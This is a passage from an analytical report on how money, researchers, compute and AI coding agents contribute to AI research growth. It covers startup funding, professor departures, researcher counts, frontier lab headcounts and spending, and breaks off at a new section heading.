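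PitchBook's American figures show AI deals roughly level in the first half of 2026. PitchBook-NVCA estimate that 5,674 American companies in all industries raised their first round in those six months, which would make 2026 a record year. That is more than PitchBook had projected for the whole of 2025, yet the pace of all American deals rose by only 18%. The jump in first rounds seems more likely to reflect a change in how PitchBook estimates missing deals than a sudden doubling in new startups.

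The number of AI deals grew by at most a few per cent in a year when the money invested nearly tripled.

### Which startups do research that moves the field

Companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, but a few organisations build the most capable ones, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI and Anthropic began as startups and still depend on outside investors. Most other AI startups use models trained by such labs. A founder can pay for access to a model and add software for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts, without ever training a large model. The median AI deal of early 2026 was $4.9 million, enough to pay a small team for a year or two but far too little to train a frontier model.

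Between these two groups is a set of young companies whose founders raised very large sums mainly to do research:

- Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded, raised a $2 billion seed round in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion.
- Safe Superintelligence is the company of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It set out to build a safe superintelligence before selling any product.
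- Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers started, develops models whose weights anyone can download.
- AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised a $1 billion seed round in March 2026. LeCun previously led AI research at Meta and argues that AI should learn how the physical world works, not just how text continues.
- humans& raised $480 million in January 2026. Its founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI.
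- Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million the same month to find ways of training models on much less data.

Though few, these companies matter for research because several pursue ideas that the large labs have treated as secondary. If one of those ideas works, the whole field can copy it. But investors backed them on the founders' reputations because there was little else to judge at the seed stage, so a large round is not evidence of a discovery.

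Some startups support research without publishing any. Etched and MatX, which each raised $500 million in early 2026, design chips for AI. Mercor finds doctors, lawyers and other experts whose work the labs use to train models. Startups that build on others' models also contribute money by passing part of their revenue to the labs as fees. A count of 3,499 newly funded companies weights each of these startups the same as a new frontier lab.

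### Hiring the team without buying the company

Startups can lose their researchers to larger companies without closing or being sold. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a startup that made AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of the startup's technology. The licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could still use the technology and license it to others. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with the startup Inflection AI in 2024.

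In a deal like this, the buyer hires the people it wants without taking over the company. They can start work at once, and the buyer may avoid the merger review that an acquisition would bring. The startup can use the licence fee to pay its investors. It survives without the people who led its research, and a database may still list it as an active AI company. Ordinary acquisitions are easier to track. CB Insights counted 266 acquisitions of AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every seven AI funding deals.

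The researchers keep working in either case, often with more compute than before. The field may lose a separate line of research if the new employer puts them to work on its own products. But the hope of such a payout may encourage other researchers to start companies. Gofman and Jin cite earlier studies on both sides of this question. Jin found that the prospect of funding or a purchase by a large technology company encourages people to found startups, while Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales argued that large platforms create a "kill zone" around their business. Neither study is about licence-and-hire deals, which are too recent for there to be much evidence about them.

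Employees also commonly leave companies to start firms. Babina and Howell found that more of them do so when companies do more research and development. Several of the research startups above fit that pattern.

### Professors who leave

Companies also recruit from universities, where many future founders learn about AI. In a 2024 *Journal of Finance* study, Gofman and Jin asked whether students start fewer AI companies after their professors leave.

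A search of LinkedIn profiles found 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved wholly or partly into business between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded startups. One professor moved in 2004, and 40 moved in each of 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost at least one, they accounted for about 5% of citations to AI professors' work in the years to 2011 and almost 19% in 2018.

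Gofman and Jin then took 504 people who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and gone on to found AI startups, 432 companies in all. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

ln(1 + N) = university effect + year effect + β × D + φ × R

N is the number of future AI founders who graduate from a university in a given year. D is the share of the university's AI professors who left per year, averaged over a period before that graduation. R is the rank of its computer science department. The university effect controls for lasting differences, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect controls for anything that affects all universities at once. β therefore shows whether a university produces fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

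For tenured professors, β was about −2.6. D typically varied by two percentage points (one standard deviation), and a rise of that size went with about 5% fewer founders (2.6 × 0.02 = 0.052). A typical rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation also went with a 20% fall in early funding, or $1.66 million per startup.

Several details suggest that students learned less because professors left. Departures had the largest effect when they happened four to six years before graduation, before many of the students had arrived. The effect on the number of founders was concentrated in departures of deep learning professors (deep learning is the use of large neural networks), in top-ten departments, and among students with master's degrees or doctorates. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect.

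Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations:

- If a university or its city had simply gone into decline, other software startups should have suffered too, but their number and funding showed no significant change. Besides, 87% of the AI founders set up in a different city.
- If the best students had gone elsewhere, fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships should have enrolled for doctorates. Gofman and Jin traced 424 winners and found no such effect.
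- If professors had hired their students into their own startups, the effect should have grown with the money those startups raised. It did not.

The evidence is good for a study of this kind, but professors do not leave at random, and something else that affected only AI students could have contributed to the drop. The average university produced only two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop amounts to less than one founder per decade. Gofman and Jin's search probably missed some departures, since it found only about 71% of the AI professors at the four universities they checked.

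The study also doesn't show that the departures slowed AI research. It counts students' startups and the money they raised, but leaves out what the professors achieved at Google or in their own companies. Professors' startups raised an average of $19.8 million in their Series A rounds, compared with $16.1 million for startups whose founders had doctorates and $9.3 million for those whose founders had only a bachelor's degree.

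The data end in 2018, before founders could build a product on a ready-made language model. Startups that do this probably need less of what a deep-learning professor teaches, so the effect on the number of startups may be weaker now. Research-first companies still need that knowledge, but many of their founders have also worked at large labs, which now provide some of the training that universities used to.

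## Has the number of AI researchers doubled every two years?

The number of AI researchers has almost certainly doubled less often than every two years, though nobody seems to publish a reliable worldwide count. AI papers doubled about every eight years between 2013 and 2024. A few frontier labs have grown much faster. Anthropic's staff doubled about every seven and a half months from the start of 2023 to September 2026, but much of its recent hiring has been for non-research jobs.

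### Broad counts of people who work on AI

Official employment statistics are the broadest source but the least useful one here, because statistical agencies' usual lists of occupations have no separate category for AI researchers. Someone who trains language models may be counted as a computer scientist, a data scientist or a software developer, alongside many people who never work on AI.

Counts from LinkedIn and job adverts are narrower, because they include only people who list AI skills and adverts that mention them. But the wording of profiles and adverts changes with fashion. An accountant who adds "prompt engineering" to a profile raises the count without doing any research. Startups that relabel themselves as AI companies inflate the number of AI startups in the same way.

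Developers' activity is easier to count. According to Stanford HAI, users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gave AI projects 14 million stars (a kind of bookmark) in 2023 and 18.2 million in 2025. At that rate, the yearly total would double in a little over five years. On Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models, model uploads more than tripled over the same two years, doubling in 15 months or less. Neither figure is a count of people. One developer can, for example, upload dozens of slightly different versions of the same model.

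The closest thing to a headcount of AI researchers comes from Zeki, a data company that looks for people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. Its figures for 2025 include 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The figures for the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists add up to about 523,000.

This is still a broad definition of a researcher. About 42% of the Americans in the data (roughly 93,000 people) hold a doctorate, compared with 19% in India. Healthcare and software engineering are among the most common specialisms, so many of these people probably apply AI methods that others developed.

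A single year's figures allow only a rough check of the claim, because they can't give a doubling time. Doubling every two years would have meant 32-fold growth since 2015, so the same 21 countries would have had only about 16,000 AI authors and inventors in 2015. Researchers worldwide were already publishing more than 100,000 AI papers a year by then. Even if a third of those papers came from China and other countries outside the list, each of the 16,000 would have had to write about four papers a year without any co-authors. Zeki's definition of AI work differs from the one used for the paper count, but probably not by enough to make 32-fold growth believable.

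Conference attendance is another popular measure of the field's size. Total attendance at the major AI conferences was 101,120 in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest. This total counts researchers who went to three conferences three times, and organisers have trouble measuring online attendance. Attendance at ICML, another large conference, spiked in 2021, probably because it took place virtually. The total also includes ICCV, a computer-vision conference with 7,730 attendees in 2025, only in odd-numbered years. Attendance is therefore a better measure of interest in the field than of how many people do research in it.

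### Why paper counts give such different answers

Published doubling times for AI papers seem to contradict each other. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* gives about 23 months, while Douglas and Verstyuk's long-run data give about ten years.

A third count is much closer to the slower figure. Stanford HAI uses software to identify English-language computer science papers about AI from their titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public database of journal articles, conference papers, preprints and books. The number of these papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. It grew by a factor of 2.5 in eleven years, or 0.084 log points a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.2 years. In 2024 it grew by only 6.3%, and at that rate doubling would take more than eleven years.

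Most of the contradiction comes from preprints. The 23-month figure covers papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before or instead of publishing it formally. A doubling every 23 months is 0.36 log points a year. If all AI papers grew by 0.084 log points a year, the other 0.28 must have come from a rising share of AI papers appearing in the server's AI categories. On this estimate, about three quarters of the growth in preprints did not reflect growth in AI papers as a whole. (The estimate is rough, because the two counts cover different years and define AI differently.)

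The faster rate does not apply to the whole field. If the annual number of AI papers had doubled every 23 months from 2013, researchers would have published more than five million in 2024, about twenty times the actual number.

The ten-year figure is easier to reconcile with the others. It covers a longer period and a wider field, so it should be somewhat longer than the 8.2 years for AI papers during the boom.

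### From papers to people

The number of researchers can grow faster or slower than the number of papers. The link between them is

authors = papers × authors per paper / papers per author

so in log points,

growth of authors = growth of papers + growth of authors per paper − growth of papers per author

For the number of authors to double every two years, it would have to grow by 0.35 log points a year. Growth in the number of papers accounts for 0.084 of that, so the remaining 0.26 would have to come from larger teams or from each author writing fewer papers. Over eleven years, that 0.26 compounds to a factor of 18. If authors kept writing papers at the same rate, an average team of four in 2013 would have grown to about 70 by 2024. Some AI papers have that many authors, but the average is far lower.

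Paper counts leave out researchers who keep their results secret, and there are probably more of them than there used to be. Companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, yet they wrote only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024. They also had 19 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the hundred most-cited of 2024, though the frontier labs were hiring quickly during that period. Paper counts therefore understate the growth of research inside companies. Even so, the number of researchers in the whole field could have doubled every two years only if those who don't publish now greatly outnumber those who do.

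Patents have grown much faster than papers, doubling every 2.6 years from 2010 to 2023. But growth slowed to 8.2% in 2024, and at that rate the next doubling would take almost nine years.

Patents are also a weak guide to the number of inventors, because countries apply different standards. China's share of AI patents rose from under 20% to 74% in about a decade. The US share was only 12% in 2024, but US patents received over half of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010. Some of the growth probably reflects how readily Chinese organisations patent their work, rather than how many people do that work.

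### Fewer researchers move to the United States

Migration can raise a country's count of researchers without changing the world total. It now adds very few to the US count. According to Zeki's data, the net inflow of AI authors and inventors fell from about 325 a month at the peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

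At the peak rate, migration would add almost 3,900 people a year, or nearly 2% of the current number of researchers in the United States. At the 2025 rate, it adds about 310, or 0.14%. Growth in the number of researchers now depends almost entirely on people who already live in the country, including foreign students who stay after their degrees.

No single country has clearly gained the researchers who stopped coming to the United States. Britain gained about five a month in 2025 and Saudi Arabia three, while Canada lost seven and India 17. Part of the recent fall may be due to a delay in the data, since people who move may not publish from their new address for some time.

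### Staff at the frontier labs

Staff numbers at the frontier labs come from public reporting and market research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, bases its *AI companies* database on statements by the companies and their executives and on established news outlets. It aims to count only full-time, permanent staff. Market research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell their own estimates, which they may base on LinkedIn profiles, surveys of companies and news reports.

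The next table shows growth rates from each kind of source as of September 2025.

| Lab | Yearly growth, public reports | Doubling time | Yearly growth, mostly market research | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| Anthropic | 3.0-fold | 8 months | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | 1.4-fold | 25 months |

Google DeepMind comes closest to doubling every two years, but its figure is the least reliable of the three. Half of the data points come from a single source. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, so some of the growth may come from people who already worked at Google. Epoch AI warns against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI, because many of OpenAI's employees do support jobs that other parts of Google do for DeepMind.

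OpenAI's staff also grew at close to the two-year pace, doubling every two to two and a half years between 2016 and February 2023. The company had 52 people in 2016, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's database, and 375 in February 2023, according to the technology news site The Information. The range in the doubling time reflects uncertainty about the month of the first count. OpenAI then doubled to 770 employees before the end of 2023.

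Several younger AI companies expanded just as quickly that year. The Information reported that Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275 people, and Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, from 139 to 300. Both companies started small and grew after large funding rounds. A company of 85 people needs 170 hires to triple in size, compared with 10,000 for a company of 5,000.

If the market-research trends continued, OpenAI would have about 210,000 employees by July 2030 and Anthropic 160,000, similar in size to the largest software companies today. By 2047, OpenAI would employ 32 billion people, several times the world's population, so such growth must end before then.

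So far Anthropic has kept to its trend. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its staff therefore grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or 2.7-fold a year, and doubled every eight and a half months. At that pace it would have about 11,000 employees in July 2027, which matches the projection made two years earlier from the market-research trend. The trend based on public reports gave a projection of 14,000.

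### Why the sources disagree

Market-research estimates of OpenAI's headcount are about two and a half times as high as figures based on public reports. The trend based on public reports reaches 7,400 employees in July 2027, but the market-research estimates had already reached that number in September 2025. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

Sources differ on whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is larger. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* described OpenAI and Anthropic as well behind Google DeepMind in staff, but market-research estimates put OpenAI at 7,400 people and Google DeepMind at 6,700.

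Anthropic is the best test case because its own figures are now public. *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives quarterly estimates. The table compares them with counts from Anthropic's filing and The Information.

| Date | Company or press count | Workforce data company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 85 | 447 | 362 |
| End of 2023 | 300 | 729 | 429 |
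| End of 2024 | 940 | 1,341 | 401 |

The estimate was five times too high at first and 43% too high two years later, but the difference stayed close to 400 people. The simplest explanation is that Revelio Labs counts a fairly fixed group of people who aren't Anthropic employees. They could be contractors, or people whose online profiles wrongly name the company. The data for 2026 list 133 employees in sub-Saharan Africa with a median salary of $14,000, compared with $222,000 in North America. These 133 are unlikely to be regular Anthropic staff.

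Besides inflating the totals, a fixed surplus makes growth look slower while the company is small, then makes it appear to speed up as the surplus becomes a smaller share of the count. Revelio Labs's figures show Anthropic's growth speeding up, from 63% in 2023 to 84% in 2024 and 134% in 2025, whereas the company and press counts show it slowing, from about 250% in 2023 to 210% in 2024 and 170% a year after that.

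The slower growth fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, he said the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. Any slowdown must have been short. The site also gives a figure of 1,097 employees in 2025, which it describes as a 471% increase since 2022. That implies about 190 people in 2022, more than twice the 85 reported in the press.

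Press reports have the opposite weakness. Epoch AI warns that a headcount may already be months old when it is published. Palazzolo (2026), in a company profile last updated in mid-May, puts Anthropic's headcount at around 3,000. If the company grew steadily between the two dates in the filing, it passed 3,000 at the beginning of March and had about 3,700 employees by mid-May. An error of that size can badly distort a growth rate measured over six months, though it is harmless over several years.

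Vague dates cause a similar problem. Some market-research estimates give only a year, so anyone fitting a trend has to choose a day, usually July 1. Choosing a different day can change a lab's yearly growth factor by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0 to 2.4.

### How many of them do research

Total staff numbers increasingly overstate research staff, because the labs now hire mostly for other work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the vacancies on the labs' careers pages in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of that increase came from openings for technical staff who help customers use AI in their businesses.

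The number of research vacancies was small. OpenAI had 21 openings for chip development, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in all, including about 50 for research and almost 200 for sales.

The number of vacancies is a poor measure of staff, because one advert for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. The labs don't appear to publish a regular breakdown of their employees, and outside estimates don't give the number of researchers either. Revelio Labs divides Anthropic's staff into sales and marketing (36%), finance and operations (35%) and engineering (29%), with no category for research. If all the researchers are in engineering, there were at most about 1,400 of them in June 2026, and that figure includes everyone who builds products or maintains servers.

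Anthropic's research staff may have grown more slowly than its total staff. Suppose that half of its 940 employees at the end of 2024 did research. By September 2026, the company had added 4,360 people. If 12% of them were researchers, as in the job postings, research staff would have grown from 470 to about 990, doubling in 19 months, while total staff doubled in less than nine. If 30% were researchers, the doubling time would be 11 months.

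The starting share is a guess, and turnover would complicate the calculation. Research is also hard to separate from other technical work, since engineers who build training systems contribute to research too. Still, unless research made up a much larger share of hires than of vacancies, Anthropic's research staff grew far more slowly than its headcount, though it probably more than doubled every two years.

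Outsourcing makes it even harder to compare headcounts between labs. In March 2026 xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data. Other labs tend to give this work to outside firms, so it usually doesn't add to their headcount. Google's existing sales teams handle Google DeepMind's Gemini models, so a larger share of DeepMind's staff may do research than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

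Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which will show whether hiring keeps shifting from research to sales. But even an exact count of researchers would no longer capture all research labour, because AI agents do some of the work.

### How much the labs add to the whole field

The frontier labs employ too few people for their hiring to change the growth of the whole field much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed about 16,400 people in September 2025, according to the higher estimates, which come from market research. Even if all of them did research, they would equal only about 3% of the 523,000 authors and inventors in Zeki's data, which exclude China.

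If these labs doubled their staff in a year while the rest of the field grew by 8.8%, the average growth rate of AI papers, the total would grow by 11.6%. At that rate, it would double in a little over six years. The labs' share would rise each year if they kept doubling, but for now the total depends mostly on the rest of the field.

Even this overstates the labs' contribution, because many of their recruits were already AI researchers. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But the number of researchers at a few labs, which has grown several times as fast as the field, may matter more for progress at the frontier than the field's size.

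## Does the money buy people, computing power or automated research?

Most of the money buys computing power. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute and infrastructure as on staff, though part of that compute served customers. The labs also use a fast-growing amount of compute to run AI agents that write code and help with experiments. They don't publish the share of research spending that goes to these agents, so it is hard to tell how much research the agents add.

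### What a frontier lab pays for

A frontier lab's four main costs are staff, experiments to test ideas, the final training runs that produce the models it releases, and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers).

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2 billion for inference, according to a summary of Epoch AI's analysis on Longterm Wiki. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that only 10% of the R&D compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. That makes about $0.5 billion for the runs that produced released models and $4.5 billion for experiments.

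"Experiments" here covers all training that did not directly shape a public model, so it would include a very large run for a model that OpenAI never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite ratios similar to OpenAI's for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. The cost of the final run, which people usually quote for a famous model, therefore leaves out most of the computing used to develop it.

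Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from The Information's reports of the company's projections.

| Share of total spending | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
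| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

R&D compute was the largest cost at all three companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate, from Cottier and colleagues (2024), that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. The newer accounts roughly agree. Excluding inference and other costs, staff accounted for 25% of spending at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. These percentages cover all employees, so the share for researchers alone was lower.

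The gap between compute and personnel spending has since widened. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The article puts personnel expense at $3.152 billion for the same six months. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply total operating costs of about $17 billion, so compute made up 53% and personnel 19%.

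Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, when staff cost $1.7 billion. The company doesn't appear to have said how much of that compute went to research. If half did, staff would account for about a quarter of research costs, even if all employees were counted as researchers. The true share is probably well below the old estimate of a third.

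Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, doubling every six months, and OpenAI's about threefold, doubling every seven and a half months. Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold a year, so its compute spending per employee has risen by about half each year.

### From spending to research effort

A lab that doubles its research budget gets twice as much research effort only if the prices of people and compute stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues express this as an identity, with all growth rates in log points:

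growth of effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

The growth rate of a lab's input prices is the average of the growth rates of pay and compute prices, weighted by how much the lab spends on each.

Suppose a lab doubles its research budget in a year (0.69 log points), spending a third on staff and the rest on compute. Pay per researcher rises by 50% (0.41 log points), while the price of compute stays the same. Input prices overall therefore rise by a third of 0.41, or 0.14 log points. Subtracting this from the budget growth shows that research effort grew by 0.56 log points (using unrounded figures), or 75%. The rest of the extra money went to higher pay for the same work.

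| Change in pay | Change in compute price | Growth of effort when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| +50% | None | 75% |
| +100% | None | 59% |
| +50% | −20% | 103% |

The last row shows that cheaper compute can cancel out a large pay rise. A lab that spent all its money on people would not benefit from cheaper compute, so the same 50% pay rise would limit its growth in effort to 33%.

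In practice it is hard to know which row applies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. Compute prices also rise at times. Spot prices, which buyers without a long contract pay, rose by more than 40% from a low in February 2026. The labs could build their own index, but they don't publish one. Without it, even a perfect record of their spending would not show how fast their research effort has grown.

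The other way to estimate effort is to count the inputs directly instead of using prices. Growth of effort is then the average growth of researchers, experimental compute and AI labour, again weighted by spending. These weights make sense if labs spend their money well. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of salary, a lab would move money from staff to compute until the two were equal. An input's share of spending then reflects how much research would grow if the lab had 1% more of that input. But labs sign compute contracts long in advance and can misjudge what they need, so the shares reflect what they expected, which may have been wrong.

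Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so effort also triples, whatever the weights. But their staff figure is total headcount, which has probably grown faster than research staff. Anthropic's job postings suggest that its research staff doubled every 11 to 19 months. At that rate, and with a weight of one third for people, effort would grow 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The correction is small because people now get less weight than compute.

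### What researchers cost

Competition for a few well-known researchers has pushed some offers very high. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta disputed this. A bonus of that size would pay for almost 80 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's employee costs averaged about $107,000 a month per employee, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing. Salaries, cash bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes therefore came to roughly $38,000 a month per employee.

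Paying researchers in stock uses no cash. Instead, existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. As long as investors value the company highly, it can offer researchers far more pay without running fewer experiments. Anthropic's staff costs look large in its accounts, but about two thirds of them took no money away from compute in that quarter.

The average cost per employee seems to have fallen during 2026. If staff numbers grew steadily, Anthropic had about 3,300 employees on average in the first half of the year and 4,700 in the third quarter. The monthly cost per employee would then have dropped from about $160,000 to $120,000. (Kabir's figure is lower than $120,000 because it uses the number of staff at the end of the quarter.)

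Researchers did not necessarily become cheaper to employ. Most of Anthropic's openings were for other jobs, which may pay less, and the accounting cost of stock awards can vary a lot from one quarter to the next. To measure how much pay has risen, one would have to track pay for the same kind of researcher over several years. A few enormous offers are not a good measure, because they are for people whom several companies want at once.

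High pay offers can also move researchers between labs without adding any to the field. Higher pay may eventually draw people from physics, finance or other kinds of software, but they need time to retrain, and a new doctorate takes years. So in the short run, extra money tends to raise pay more than it raises the number of researchers.

Suppose the number of researchers grows only a third as fast, in log points, as the money spent on them. Doubling the money would then bring 26% more researchers and raise spending per researcher by 59%. To double its research staff, a lab would have to multiply its salary budget by eight.

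Adding compute also involves delays, since chip factories and data centres take time to build. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, accounts for these delays by including extra costs for expanding the stock of compute.

### Can compute replace researchers?

If pay keeps rising, a lab could try to do the same research with fewer people and more compute. It might test fifty versions of an idea automatically instead of asking an experienced researcher to pick the best three. How far this can go depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as it can,

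ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where E is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute. With σ = 2, the lab would use four times as much compute per researcher, because one can easily stand in for the other. With σ = 0.2, it would use only 15% more. The formula that Douglas and Verstyuk use for AI research has σ = 1 built in, so it can't help to settle the question.

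Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the labs' own behaviour. They compared changes in the price of researchers relative to compute with changes in the mix of the two that the labs chose. In one version of their model, compute could readily replace researchers, while in the other the labs needed both in fairly fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

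The versions differ in what they count as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small training runs, cheaper chips make experiments cheaper, and the labs' heavy buying of compute looks like a switch away from people. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If experiments have to be close in size to the newest models, each one needs more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite training compute growing by a factor of four to five a year. Such experiments become more expensive even as chips get cheaper, so the labs' extra compute may buy no more experiments than before.

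Labs also bought more compute because they had raised more money and had found that larger models worked better. Neither reason has much to do with the price of researchers, and it is hard to separate their effects in an estimate based on data from a few companies.

Staff's falling share of Anthropic's costs is weak evidence that σ is above 1. When compute becomes cheaper relative to people, its share of spending rises only if it can replace people fairly easily. But Anthropic's compute bill also includes the compute used to serve customers, whose use of Claude has grown enormously.

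An experiment inside a lab would provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be for a lab to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, neither can readily replace the other.

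### AI agents as research labour

Agents complicate the division between people and compute, because they are compute that does some of the work of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how quickly its researchers took them up. At the start of the year the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, made only modest use of coding agents. By the middle of August the figure was more than $600 a day, valued at the prices that OpenAI charges outside customers. Over a year of 250 working days that would be $150,000. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, puts this at up to $2.5 million a year. ("Researcher" here includes managers and people who build research infrastructure.)

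Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Growth was uneven, though. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing a plateau at around $150 a day into July, then a steep climb to about $600. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Because the figure is in dollars rather than tasks, a more expensive model can account for part of such a jump.

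Two other measures imply nearly the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, or one doubling every 27 days. In *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, Neely (2026) reports that the list-price value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or eight doublings in about eight months.

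All of this growth started from a very small base. A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. It also can't keep doubling every month for long. Even if coding took up only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in July, its share could double just over three more times.

The dollar values also exaggerate the cost because, as Neely notes, Anthropic does not pay list prices for its own model. Neely also notes that Anthropic's monthly usage first exceeded its monthly personnel expense, excluding stock, in April. If cash pay per employee was the same then as in the third quarter, that month's personnel expense was roughly $130 million. Five more monthly doublings would have taken internal usage to over $4 billion in September, compared with about $3.3 billion a month for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. Unless most of the growth came before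 April, the list price must be well above the actual cost.

The same weighted average as before gives an idea of how much this labour could add to research effort. Suppose the compute that runs research agents doubles every month for a year, which is growth of 8.3 log points. If this compute accounts for an average of 1% of research spending over that year, it adds 0.08 log points, or about 9%, to the lab's effort. At 5%, it adds 0.42 log points, or 52%. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share, which is the most important number for judging the effect of AI labour.

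Counting agents' working hours doesn't solve the problem, because an hour of an agent's time need not be worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in August. Until June, agents' total running time had been below human working time. The August figure is a little under 25 hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night. But agents can spend those hours on failed attempts, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents did.

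Some signs still suggest that the agents do useful work. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company's compute had also grown. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came.

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates for a contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built different things.

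Surveys give larger and vaguer numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite technical workers who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff who reported a factor of about four, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Code output has risen even more. Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But agents can very easily write long programs, which are not necessarily better than short ones.

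### More agent work without faster progress

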